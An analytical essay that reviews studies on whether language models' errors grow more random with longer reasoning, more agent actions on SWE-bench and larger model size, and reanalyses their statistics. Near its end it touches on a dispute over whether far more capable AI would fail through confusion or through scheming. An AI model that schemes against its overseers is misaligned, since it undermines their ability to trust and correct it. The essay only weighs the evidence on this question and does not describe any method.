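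Accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning got longer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the smallest model got 82.2% right with its normal 385 tokens of reasoning. This went up to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens but dropped to 70.3% at about 16,000.

Ghosal and colleagues also measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers become more varied. For the smallest model on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at the normal length to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 after a modest extension and then to 3.0 at about 16,000 tokens, six times the normal length. Accuracy on MATH-500 first rose 1.5 points, then fell to about five points below its starting level. They report a similar rise in entropy for the other models.

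They explain the rise and fall in accuracy with a simple model, in which answers are points on a line and the reward is highest at the target. If $d$ is the distance from the model's average answer to the target, and $s$ is the variance of the answers plus the squared width of the reward curve, then the expected reward is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}\;e^{-d^2/2s}$$

This is largest when $s=d^2$. Some randomness helps a model whose average answer is far from the target, because a few of its answers land near the target by chance. Beyond that point, more randomness spreads the answers out so that fewer land near the target. On this view, the early improvement came from luck rather than better reasoning. But answers to mathematics problems aren't points on a line, and the same early improvement would appear if the first "Wait" led the model to correct real mistakes.

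The entropy figures look like strong evidence that longer reasoning causes more varied answers, but they don't measure the same thing as the random share. Ghosal and colleagues generated one piece of reasoning, extended it, and then sampled several answers from its end. Hägele and colleagues started every run afresh. If $z$ stands for the reasoning and $f$ for the answer, the variance between fresh runs is

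$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid z)\big]}_{\text{same reasoning, different answers}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_z\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid z]\big)}_{\text{different reasoning}}$$

The entropy corresponds to the first term. At normal length it was close to zero on MATH-500, so the answer was almost fixed once the model had written its reasoning. Any disagreement between fresh runs therefore had to come from differences in the reasoning, which this experiment did not measure.

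The largest entropy value is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy. At about 16,000 tokens on MATH-500, the model was still right 78.3% of the time. For the entropy of its answers to reach 3.0, the other 21.7% would have to be spread over more than a thousand different wrong answers per question if the researchers measured entropy in bits, or tens of thousands if they used natural logarithms. More likely, the figure also includes differences in how the model wrote the same answer. The drop in accuracy shows that something went wrong, but the size of the jump in entropy is weak evidence of how many different answers the model gave.

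Forced continuation may also have little in common with ordinary long reasoning. Appending "Wait" to a model's finished text can prompt it to re-examine a good answer, and Hägele and colleagues point out that inserted words may not reflect natural overthinking. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) adds that accuracy may improve, decline or stay level when researchers append the word.

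Models also write "Wait" unprompted, often when they are about to check or revise something. Hägele and colleagues measured how often the word appeared relative to the length of Qwen3 models' reasoning. If self-correction makes answers more consistent, the random share of error should be lower on questions where "Wait" is more frequent. They found no clear relationship on GPQA, while on MMLU the share was higher where the word was more frequent, with similar results across model sizes. The researchers thought this might reflect overcautious checking and did not analyze it further. It is equally possible that models write "Wait" more often when they are confused, just as they may reason for longer when confused.

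### What long reasoning contains

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, found that most of the steps in long reasoning weren't needed to reach the correct answer. If length caused randomness by giving a model more chances to go wrong, one would instead expect long reasoning to consist of many necessary steps, each with its own risk of error. They gave four reasoning models 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, with three runs per problem. For each run that ended in a correct answer, they cut the reasoning off after the first step, the second step and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. They counted every step after the earliest correct answer as redundant.

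Between 61% and 93% of the steps were redundant, depending on the model and the problem set. In six of the eight combinations, the first step was enough in at least half of the correct runs. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps on a problem that asked for the domain of $\log x^2$, although it could have answered correctly after one. The rest derived the result again and discussed which base the logarithm had. There were exceptions, such as a problem about number bases on which the model needed all 45 of its steps.

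Harder problems did require more steps. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps before it could answer correctly on the easiest level of MATH-500, and 19 on the hardest. Even on the hardest level, 59% of its steps were redundant.

These figures cover only runs that ended correctly, so they can't show how wrong answers arise. But they suggest that token counts are a poor measure of how much work a question takes. A run can be twice as long as another because the model checked a settled answer ten more times, and there is no obvious reason why the extra checks should change the answer.

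An unusually long run seems to mean different things for different models. Zhai and colleagues sorted all runs on MATH-500, including the wrong ones, by length and divided them into ten equal groups.

| Model | Highest accuracy in any group | Accuracy in the longest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100% | 84.4% |

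DeepSeek-R1 and the small model trained on its output were less accurate when their runs were very long. Zhai and colleagues conclude that these two models write more on problems they have trouble solving. They attribute length in QwQ and Qwen3, both from Alibaba, mainly to a general tendency to write at length. The groups mix easy and hard problems, so part of the drop in accuracy again reflects difficulty. Some of it may also come from the reported limit of 8,192 tokens, since a model that is cut off before it answers gets no credit.

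This is a problem for the view that length is only a symptom of uncertainty. If Qwen3 writes at length out of habit, its long and short runs on the same question should be about equally random. Yet in the median split by Hägele and colleagues, the longer half of Qwen3's runs had the higher random share. Perhaps GPQA's science questions are hard for Qwen3, and it writes at length out of habit only on easy mathematics problems. The two teams also used different Qwen3 models. If neither difference explains the result, the extra length itself must cause some of the randomness.

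### How far the link is causal

On present evidence, length is a good warning sign of random error but probably not a major cause of it in ordinary use. The median split shows that long runs disagree more than short ones even on the same question, which difficulty alone can't explain. But when Hägele and colleagues allowed models to reason for longer, the random share barely changed, and it fell for most models. Althoubi likewise found that switching reasoning on makes wrong answers coincide more often. The best evidence that length does harm comes from small models that researchers made reason far past the point where they would have stopped. Their accuracy fell, so extreme length can probably do harm.

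Researchers could run a more decisive experiment fairly easily by starting many runs on the same question, stopping each at a random point and making the model answer. Because chance would decide the length, runs that were going badly would be no more likely to end up in the long group. If answers disagreed more at later stopping points, longer reasoning would be the cause. Zhai and colleagues already stop runs at every step, but they keep only those that end correctly, which removes most of the disagreement. All the models in the budget, "Wait" and truncation experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so it would make sense to try this on newer ones.

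When a model takes unusually long to answer a question, asking again and comparing the answers is worthwhile. But lowering the thinking budget to prevent long runs would probably make the problem worse.

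## Coding agents that take more actions

A coding agent's mistakes stay in the files it keeps working on, so long runs might end in more varied ways than short ones. Hägele and colleagues found that the random share of error rises with the number of actions. But their coding measure counts individual tests, and how it weights them could produce part of the rise even if the agents became no more erratic.

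### Thirty attempts at 500 repairs

The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini thirty times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using testing software from the UK AI Security Institute. The agents worked in a simple loop with only a command line. A run could last at most one hour and 250 messages, or about 125 actions if a command and its output count as separate messages.

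Each task comes with repair tests, which fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the reported problem, and regression tests, which pass on the original code and should still pass afterwards. Hägele and colleagues recorded each run as a list with a 1 for every test passed and a 0 for every test failed, so the target is a list of ones.

Let $p_j$ be the fraction of runs in which test $j$ passes. The error on that test is $1-p_j$, of which $(1-p_j)^2$ is systematic and $p_j(1-p_j)$ is random. Averaging over the tests in a task and dividing gives

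$$\text{random share for one task}=\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{\sum_j (1-p_j)}$$

This share is an average of the tests' pass rates, each weighted by the test's error, as in the share for a set of questions. A test that never passes pulls the share towards 0, and one that passes in 90% of runs pulls it towards 0.9.

### What happened as agents took more actions

Hägele and colleagues grouped the tasks by the average number of actions an agent took on them, as they had grouped questions by reasoning length. The random share of error was higher in the groups with more actions. o3-mini had the lowest share on tasks where it took few actions, but its share rose more steeply than any other model's, including o4-mini's.

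The steep rise for o3-mini may reflect more sustained work on some tasks rather than more erratic behavior. The model performed badly overall but scored higher on tasks where it took more actions, which the researchers attribute to greater engagement with those tasks. An agent that gives up after a few commands leaves the code unchanged and fails the same tests every time, so its random share is 0. If it works longer and sometimes succeeds, its pass rates and random share both rise.

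The trend looked much the same when the researchers counted all the tokens an agent wrote, or only its reasoning tokens, instead of its actions. These checks add only a little evidence, since an agent that takes more actions nearly always writes more. Sonnet 4 reasoned only before its first action because of how the testing software worked, so its reasoning count reflects only how long it planned at the start.

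The researchers also split each task's runs at the median number of actions. Random error made up a much larger share of the total error in the half with more actions, although both halves solved about the same percentage of tasks.

Still, the split is less convincing here than for the science questions. An agent solves a task only if every test passes, so a run that fails one test gets the same score as a run that fails a hundred. Long runs could solve as many tasks as short ones but break more working code on the tasks they fail, which would change the random share without changing the score.

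### Broken code and unfinished runs

A single broken run can greatly increase the random share of the error. Suppose a task has one repair test and 99 regression tests, and an agent fails the repair test but passes all the regression tests in every run. The error is 0.01, all of it systematic, so the random share is 0. If the agent instead leaves a typing error in the file in one of the thirty runs and all 100 tests fail, the error rises to 0.043 and the random share to 0.74, even though the agent still fails the task in all thirty runs and fails in the same way in 29 of them.

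Longer runs give an agent more chances to do such damage. Hägele and colleagues report that test-level error rose with the number of actions. If that was also true of o3-mini, which solved more of its longer tasks, its failed runs must have broken more tests. Anyone can check how much this matters by recomputing the share from the released data, using either the repair tests alone or a single pass-or-fail result per task.

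The headline result suggests that an agent's attempts at the repair themselves become less consistent. That agents occasionally break a project's code is a different finding, though it is still a real failure that users would want to know about.

The time and message limits probably work in the other direction. If a run reached either limit, Hägele and colleagues scored it as if the agent had changed nothing, so it failed the repair tests and passed the regression tests. A run in which the agent had finished the repair and was checking it would get the same results as one in which the agent had broken much of the project. An agent that reaches a limit on every attempt at a task therefore has a random share of 0 on that task. The runs that reach a limit are mostly the longest ones, so the rule should lower the random share where the researchers found it to be high.

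The exception is a task on which only some runs reach a limit. If the agent solves it in fifteen runs and runs out of time in the other fifteen, the share is 0.5, and the variation may be due to something as trivial as a slow connection. How often this happened therefore matters. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page describing the research organisation's own tests on this benchmark, reports that models rarely reached the evaluators' limits unless they were stuck in a loop. Those limits were on tokens and quite generous, so this is only weak evidence that the problem was rare.

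### Tests that reject correct code

Agents fail some tasks in SWE-bench Verified even when they do what the task asked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark).

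In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task is to write a tool that reads Python's type hints. Its test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name fails before any test in the file runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three, because the original programmer fixed all three together.

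Sources differ on how common such flaws are. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" but had earlier put its error rate at 5–10%. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, assumed in a study of project maintainers' reviews of agents' code that the tests reject no acceptable solutions. It called this fairly reasonable because people had already screened the tests. OpenAI's figure seems more reliable, since its reviewers went through the suspicious tasks one at a time.

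A test that rejects every correct solution adds systematic error, as a mistake in an answer key does. Its effect on the trend depends on how long agents work on the flawed tasks. If agents finish quickly, unaware that a hidden test requires a certain name, the flawed tasks make the rise look steeper. If agents struggle for a long time, the flawed tasks hide part of a real rise. The median split avoids this problem because the same flawed tests apply to both halves.

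OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the required parameter from the release notes of Django, a web framework. If a model retrieves such a detail in some runs and not in others, a flawed test produces random error too.

### Why accumulated slips are not enough

The obvious explanation for the rise is that small mistakes accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and a single mistake makes the task fail. It then completes 82% of tasks with 20 steps, 37% of tasks with 100 steps and 5% of tasks with 300.

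But the random share of error falls as the task gets longer. If the only possible results are pass and fail, there is only one way to be wrong, so the random share for a task equals its success rate, which drops from 0.82 to 0.37 to 0.05. Every failure began as a random slip, perhaps at a different step each time, but nearly all the error on the longest task counts as systematic because the agent almost always gets the same result.

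Scoring by individual tests weakens this a little, since two failed runs can fail different tests. But the share is still an average of pass rates, and slips reduce pass rates, so independent slips alone can't explain why the share went up.

Slips and flawed tasks together could partly explain it. The last column of this table assumes that 16% of tasks at every length are impossible, to match OpenAI's audit, and that the agent slips on the rest at the same rate as before.

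| Steps | Success on possible tasks | Random share, all tasks possible | Random share, 16% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.04 |

On short tasks the agent rarely makes mistakes, so most of the error comes from the impossible tasks and the random share of error is low. With more steps, random failures on the other tasks outweigh the failures on impossible ones, and the share rises. It peaks somewhere between 20 and 50 steps, then falls because the success rate on the possible tasks keeps dropping. The agent is equally reliable at every step, so the share can rise over the first few dozen steps without the agent becoming more error-prone. Tasks that are impossible for a particular model because it lacks some knowledge would have the same effect as flawed tasks.

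This account does not explain the median split. If slips were the cause, the runs with more actions should have solved clearly fewer tasks, but they solved about as many.

### Success on longer tasks

Real agents fail more on longer tasks, but it is unclear whether their errors are independent. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The tasks take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. With three repeats and two kinds of agent loop, this came to 23,392 runs. In the plain loop, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

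The type of work affected agents' performance more than the time a person would need to do it. Khanal and colleagues also scored agents with partial credit for completed subtasks. As tasks got longer, this score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for programming, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. Extracting data from a pile of reports may take a person 45 minutes but require only four to eight commands from an agent.

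Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, but their results for ten models only partly support this. They assume that medium tasks take twice as many steps as short ones and long tasks four times as many. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so if errors were independent it would complete $0.758^4$, or 33%, of the long ones, but it completed only 22.2%. By the same calculation, six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, while eight did better than predicted on long tasks.

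Their suggestion that errors are positively correlated, meaning that a confused agent stays confused, also doesn't explain the faster decline. For a given error rate per step, more runs are free of mistakes if the mistakes cluster, so the agent would succeed more often. A faster decline is easier to explain if each step of a long task is harder than a step of a short one.

The study measures reliability, meaning how often agents succeed, but doesn't compute the random share. Its "variance amplification factor" is the variance of success on the two longer groups of tasks divided by the variance on the two shorter ones. Both variances are calculated across tasks, not across repeated runs of one task, so it doesn't measure the random share either. The factor was above 2.3 for the four best models and below 1.3 for the rest, and Khanal and colleagues conclude that high variance is a sign of capability.

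Most of that follows from the success rates. A pass-or-fail result with success rate $a$ has variance $a(1-a)$, which is largest at 50%. Qwen3 32B succeeded on 72.7% of the shorter tasks and 48.8% of the longer ones, and those two rates alone give a factor of 1.26, which matches the reported one. Variance grows when a strong model's success rate falls towards 50%, such as from 94% to 83%, and shrinks when a weak model's rate falls further below 50%, such as from 18% to 5%.

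Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent's use of its tools becomes disorganised. DeepSeek V3, one of the best models, had them in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks, while most of the weaker models had almost none. This measure concerns disorder within a run, which is closer to the everyday meaning of a hot mess than the random share is. But their threshold is low. With a window of five tool calls, an agent crosses it by using four different tools if its calls were less varied just before. A competent programmer's normal sequence of listing a folder, reading a file, editing it and running the tests could therefore count as a meltdown.

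### When agents give up and where they diverge

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) found in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* that the risk of a slip varied from step to step, whereas the slips arithmetic assumes it is constant. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, a model chose between waiting and eating. Eating earned one point and ended the run, and waiting until the end earned two. The researchers collected 84,540 runs from eight models under 64 conditions, which varied the persona in the prompt and whether the model could see what others were doing.

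Models ate the marshmallow in 17.6% of runs. They ate it at the outset in 6.2% of runs, so about a third of the failures came before errors had time to accumulate. Personas may explain many of these early failures, since some prompts told the model that it was a child or that it craved the sweet. Models playing children mostly cited impulse, while those playing older people mostly weighed pros and cons.

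Bogdanov and colleagues measured reliability over time using survival analysis, a method from medical statistics for studying how long something takes to happen. Measuring what share of the error is random would require comparing repeated runs within each condition, and they don't report that comparison.

They also report that more reasoning was associated with more contradiction. Among runs that ended early, they counted words such as "because", "if" and "but" per hundred words of the model's final explanation. Statements both for waiting and for eating appeared in 0.43% of explanations in the quarter with the fewest such words, and in 1.89% in the quarter with the most. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes agents inconsistent, because the correlation is only 0.04 and the count measures the density of connecting words rather than the length of the reasoning. An explanation that weighs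 both sides before choosing will also tend to contain "but" and a statement for each side.

An agent's steps can vary without affecting the result. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, for 1,140 runs in total. The agents had ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

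Yagubyan compared pairs of runs and found that the order in which they used tools had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The details that agents passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, overlapped less, at 0.69. When agents used tools in a similar order from run to run, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the order varied more. Variation in the details was not significantly related to correctness. For example, an agent usually finds the same person whether it searches for "alice" or "Alice".

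This study measures variation between runs and scores correctness separately, so it doesn't give the share of error that is random either. The link between a stable order and success could come from difficulty, since a hard task may make a model both vary its approach and fail. Yagubyan also found that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, but the tasks took only two or three tool calls on average, so the differences could hardly have begun much later.

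### How much of coding agents' error is random

The largest set of repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified allows a rough calculation of the random share, although the study doesn't report one. To find out how much chance affects published scores, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two agent programs at two temperatures, ten times on each of the 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The score for all 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs with the same setup. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which should always select the likeliest token, because the hardware and software that run the models introduce small differences.

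DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3 32B trained for coding, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt in one of the agent programs. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% all five times. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would have solved only 0.5% all five times. So it reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails at others.

The gap between 52.9% and 15.5% is the chance that five runs on a task disagree about whether it can be solved. Let $p$ be the success rate on one task, and let $x=p(1-p)$ be the random error when the result is a single pass or fail. The chance of disagreement is

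$$1-p^5-(1-p)^5=5x(1-x)$$

Since $x$ is at most 1/4, the random error is between 1/5 and 4/15 of the gap. For DeepSWE-preview, that is between 0.075 and 0.100. Its total error is 0.656, so the random share of the error is between 0.11 and 0.15. Devstral 2, a larger coding model from Mistral, solved 63.5% of tasks on average, 76.2% in at least one of five attempts and 49.1% in all five. The random share of its error is between 0.15 and 0.20.

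At least 80% of these agents' error was therefore systematic. This is evidence against the view that coding agents are mostly erratic, but it doesn't contradict the reported trend. The calculation covers all 500 tasks together, so the random share of error could still be higher on tasks that take more actions. It also counts two runs that break different parts of a program as the same result, whereas the test-by-test measure would distinguish them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem, using a continuous score for the quality of the finished work and 52 runs per pairing on one coding task.

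More recently, Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, analysed repeated runs of two Llama models on 522 coding tasks. They attributed 53% of the variation in results to the task, 42% to chance differences between runs and 4.6% to one model being better suited to particular tasks. The 42% can't be compared directly with the earlier, much lower figure because it is a percentage of all variation in results, successes included. Multiplying it by the success rate gives the random share for pass-or-fail results, so an agent that solves a quarter of its tasks would have a random share of about 0.1.

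Shi and Assunção also examined single runs of seven models from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, on SWE-bench Verified. Of 994 failures, 448 were on 64 tasks that none of the seven models solved. That fits a benchmark in which many tasks have flawed tests, and retrying would probably have fixed few of those failures. They also trained programs to predict failure from an agent's first steps. Those steps did not measurably improve predictions that already accounted for the task's difficulty and the model working on it.

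Other benchmarks from 2026 show both inconsistent and consistent failures. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents on a wider range of work, the percentage of tasks solved in all three attempts was between a third and a half of the percentage solved at least once. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which has agents operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expenses task and 0.10 on another, while ByteDance's Doubao scored 0.10 on all three attempts. The most consistent failure was in *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve code that already works. One agent built on GPT-4.1 achieved an average improvement of exactly zero in each of five runs. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) similarly describes how coding agents' failures can be confident, repeatable and silent. All four papers measure reliability or the spread between runs, not the share of error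 that is random.

None of these studies repeats the experiment by Hägele and colleagues on agents from late 2026. Public leaderboards usually record one run per task, so Shi and Assunção (November 2026) had to study repeated runs of two old Llama models. They plan to collect repeated runs of recent models. Researchers could then compute the random share separately for tasks with more and fewer actions, after removing the tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed.

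## Model size on easy and hard tasks

Larger models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain could either repeat or vary from run to run. Hägele and colleagues found that the random share of error fell with model size on easy questions but rose on the hardest ones. The rise is noisy, and gains in accuracy could produce it even if larger models are no more erratic than smaller ones.

### Qwen3 on MMLU

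The main experiment compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on the 5,700 MMLU questions. The models share an architecture, and all reasoned before answering.

To compare model sizes on the same groups of easy and hard questions, the researchers sorted the questions by how long the largest model (32B) reasoned about each one on average, then divided them into equal groups. Accuracy fell as reasoning length rose, and the smaller models also tended to reason longer on the questions that took the 32B model longest, so the order is a reasonable proxy for difficulty.

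For each group, they plotted systematic and random error against model size. The error of language models tends to follow a power law, which means it is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and a larger $\alpha$ means faster improvement. Suppose systematic error is proportional to $N^{-\beta}$ and random error to $N^{-\rho}$. Then

$$\frac{\text{random error}}{\text{systematic error}}\;\propto\;N^{\beta-\rho}$$

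The random share therefore falls with size if $\rho$ is larger than $\beta$, and rises if it is smaller.

As models grew, systematic error fell at about the same rate in every group. Random error fell quickly on easy questions but more slowly as the questions got harder, and in the hardest group it fell more slowly than systematic error. In an example with invented rates, the two kinds of error start out equal, $\beta$ is 0.3, and the model becomes 16 times larger. The random share of error then drops from 0.50 to 0.36 if $\rho$ is 0.5, but rises to 0.57 if $\rho$ is 0.2.

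Hägele and colleagues also report that performance improved fastest on the hardest questions. This is consistent with random error falling slowest there if performance means accuracy in percentage points. For example, a model that improves from 30% to 70% correct on hard questions gains 40 points and makes 57% fewer mistakes, while one that improves from 90% to 99% on easy questions gains only nine points but makes 90% fewer mistakes.

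### GPQA, Gemma 3 and Llama 3

The researchers repeated the Qwen3 analysis on GPQA and got much the same result. Systematic error fell at a similar rate in all groups, but random error fell much more slowly on the questions that took longest.

The tests also included Gemma 3, in sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and Llama 3. On the hardest group of MMLU questions, the random share of error rose with model size for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. On the hardest GPQA questions, it tended to rise with size for all three families.

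The comparison between families is rough. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 aren't reasoning models, so the researchers had to prompt them to work step by step. On GPQA, these models copied the style of the example questions, which showed no working, and their accuracy suffered, so the researchers removed the examples. The random error of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on GPQA therefore comes only from sampling, while Qwen3's also includes the effect of changing the examples.

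Unusable answers, which count as equal probabilities for all options, may also have affected the trend for Gemma 3 and Llama 3. A model that never gives a usable answer to a question has a random share of 0 on that question, because all its runs count as identical. Small models are presumably the most likely to fail this way. If so, their random share is too low on the affected questions, and the share would rise with model size only because larger models follow instructions better. Qwen3 did not have this problem.

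Hägele and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the random share from both reasoning length and model size. Length had a much stronger effect than size on both tests. The larger models reasoned for about as long as the smaller ones, so the regression could separate the two influences. But a plain regression gives size a single slope for all questions. If size lowers the share on easy questions and raises it on hard ones, the two effects partly cancel and size looks less important than it is.

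### The dispute over model size

The abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM called this selective because incoherence fell or stayed the same in most experiments as models grew. The exceptions RobertM listed were Gemma 3 on MMLU, Gemma 3 on GPQA, and some very small models that the researchers trained to imitate an optimisation procedure. RobertM thought the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise. Even for Gemma 3, incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest.

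RobertM originally wrote that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment. David Johnston, a commenter who defended parts of the paper, replied that this was false. Sonnet 4 had a lower random share than o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and a higher one on others, and the Qwen3 results rose and fell as model size increased. Johnston also thought it strange to call Gemma 3's hardest group an exception, since it was the end of a steady trend from easy questions to hard ones. RobertM admitted that the wording was sloppy and corrected it.

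Sohl-Dickstein replied that the tally depends on how much weight each experiment gets. Of the three settings he counted, the 2023 survey and the optimisation task showed a robust link between greater intelligence and more random error, while the Qwen3 results on MMLU were mixed. He concluded that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less random on a fixed task, which is a more modest claim than the abstract's emphasis suggests.

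His count provides little evidence about language models, because the survey recorded people's impressions and the largest model in the optimisation task had about 5 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of the largest Qwen3 model. Of the three results, only the mixed one comes from measuring language models.

RobertM's count also has a problem, because Hägele and colleagues claim that the effect of size changes with difficulty. A fall in the four easier groups and a rise in the hardest one therefore supports them. By their own reading, the share in the hardest group rose in five of the six combinations of model family and test. But the three families answered the same questions, so these five results are not independent. A flaw in the questions, such as a wrong answer key, could affect all three families.

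The revised blog post still slightly overstates the finding. Hägele and colleagues originally wrote that larger models don't reliably reduce incoherence "on hard problems". They dropped those three words in the revision, although larger Qwen3 models were clearly less incoherent on easy problems.

The two sides disagree most about what the curves imply for far more capable systems. The paper predicts that as such systems take on harder tasks, their failures will become more incoherent. RobertM objected that this extends trends from tiny models to superintelligence to draw conclusions about how a superintelligence would think. Sohl-Dickstein answered that progress in AI rests on error curves that held from toy systems up to today's models, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. But those curves describe total error. The random share depends on the difference between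 two slopes, which is much harder to measure, and in the hardest group the trend is noisy even over the sizes tested. Questions that are hard for a 32B model will be easy for a much better one, and on easy questions the random share falls with size. The prediction therefore requires that tasks get harder about as fast as models improve. Johnston suggested that a well-calibrated summary would call the results extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming, which seems about right.

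### How rising accuracy changes the random share

If each question has only one tempting wrong answer, the random part of the squared error is largest at 50% accuracy and falls equally on either side. A model that improves from 30% to 70% on a question therefore has as much random error as before, while its systematic error falls by 82%. If it improves from 90% to 99%, its random error falls by 89%.

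So random error should fall slowly on hard questions because accuracy there is passing through the middle of the range. This could explain the rising share on hard questions but not the falling share on easy ones. Without persistent mistakes, the share on easy questions would also rise, from 0.90 to 0.99 in the example. For that share to fall, the model must keep getting some easy questions wrong in the same way.

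A few wrong answer keys would be enough. The earlier example had 100 easy and 100 hard questions, with three wrong keys in each set. The table adds a smaller model that also gives the true answer to those three questions in each set every time. Errors are shown as the expected number of wrong answers per 100 questions.

| Questions and model | Accuracy on the other 97 | Systematic error | Random error | Random share |
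|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, small model | 90% | 4.0 | 8.7 | 0.69 |
| Easy, large model | 99% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Hard, small model | 30% | 50.5 | 20.4 | 0.29 |
| Hard, large model | 70% | 11.7 | 20.4 | 0.63 |

As in the experiment, the share is lower for the large model on easy questions and higher on hard ones, although the large model is simply more accurate on both. Cross-entropy, the paper's main measure, exaggerates this pattern. By the approximate formula for letter answers, the share falls from 0.76 to 0.24 on the easy questions and rises from 0.41 to 0.91 on the hard ones.

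In this model, easy and hard questions lie on two sides of the same hill. If $w$ is the fraction of wrong keys and $q$ is the accuracy on the sound questions, the squared-error share is

$$\frac{(1-w)\,q\,(1-q)}{1-(1-w)\,q}$$

The share peaks when $q=1/(1+\sqrt{w})$. With three wrong keys per hundred, it peaks at 0.70, when accuracy is 85%. A still larger model that got 99% of the hard questions right would have a share of only 0.24. The rise on hard questions may therefore reverse as models continue to improve.

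Wrong keys can't be the whole explanation, however. In the table, systematic error falls by only 24% on easy questions and by 77% on hard ones, because the error from wrong keys remains. But Hägele and colleagues found that systematic error fell at similar rates in all groups.

Gaps in knowledge fit better than wrong answer keys, because larger models can fill those gaps. The next table, again with invented numbers, replaces the wrong keys with questions that a model always gets wrong because it has learned something false or lacks a fact.

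| Questions and model | Always wrong | Accuracy on the rest | Systematic error | Random error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, small model | 10 | 90% | 10.9 | 8.1 | 0.43 |
| Easy, large model | 4 | 99% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| Hard, small model | 20 | 40% | 48.8 | 19.2 | 0.28 |
| Hard, large model | 12 | 75% | 17.5 | 16.5 | 0.49 |

Systematic error now falls by a little under two thirds in both groups. Random error falls by 88% on the easy questions and by 14% on the hard ones. These figures match everything the paper reports about the Qwen3 curves, and the large model is again better in every respect.

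The higher share on hard questions is an advantage for someone who can run the model many times. On each of the 100 hard questions, the small model usually gives the wrong answer, so majority voting over enough runs would get none of them right. The large model usually answers 88 of them correctly, so voting would get all 88 right.

These examples show that the published pattern can arise even if larger models are no more erratic than smaller ones, but they don't rule out that larger models are more erratic. Larger models' wrong answers might also vary more from run to run, which would raise the random share further. The examples don't cover this possibility because they allow only one wrong answer per question.

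### Wrong answer keys in MMLU and GPQA

Both tests contain wrong answer keys, at rates close to the three per hundred in the first example. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Weighting each subject by its size, they found some flaw in 6.49% of the questions and a wrong key in 1.42%. Without weighting, 107 of the 5,700 questions, or 1.9%, had a wrong key.

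The unweighted rate better suits the set that Hägele and colleagues used, because that set also counts every subject equally, though it may not contain the same questions. If two keys per hundred are wrong instead of three, the share in the first example still falls from 0.75 to 0.33 on easy questions and rises from 0.29 to 0.66 on hard ones.

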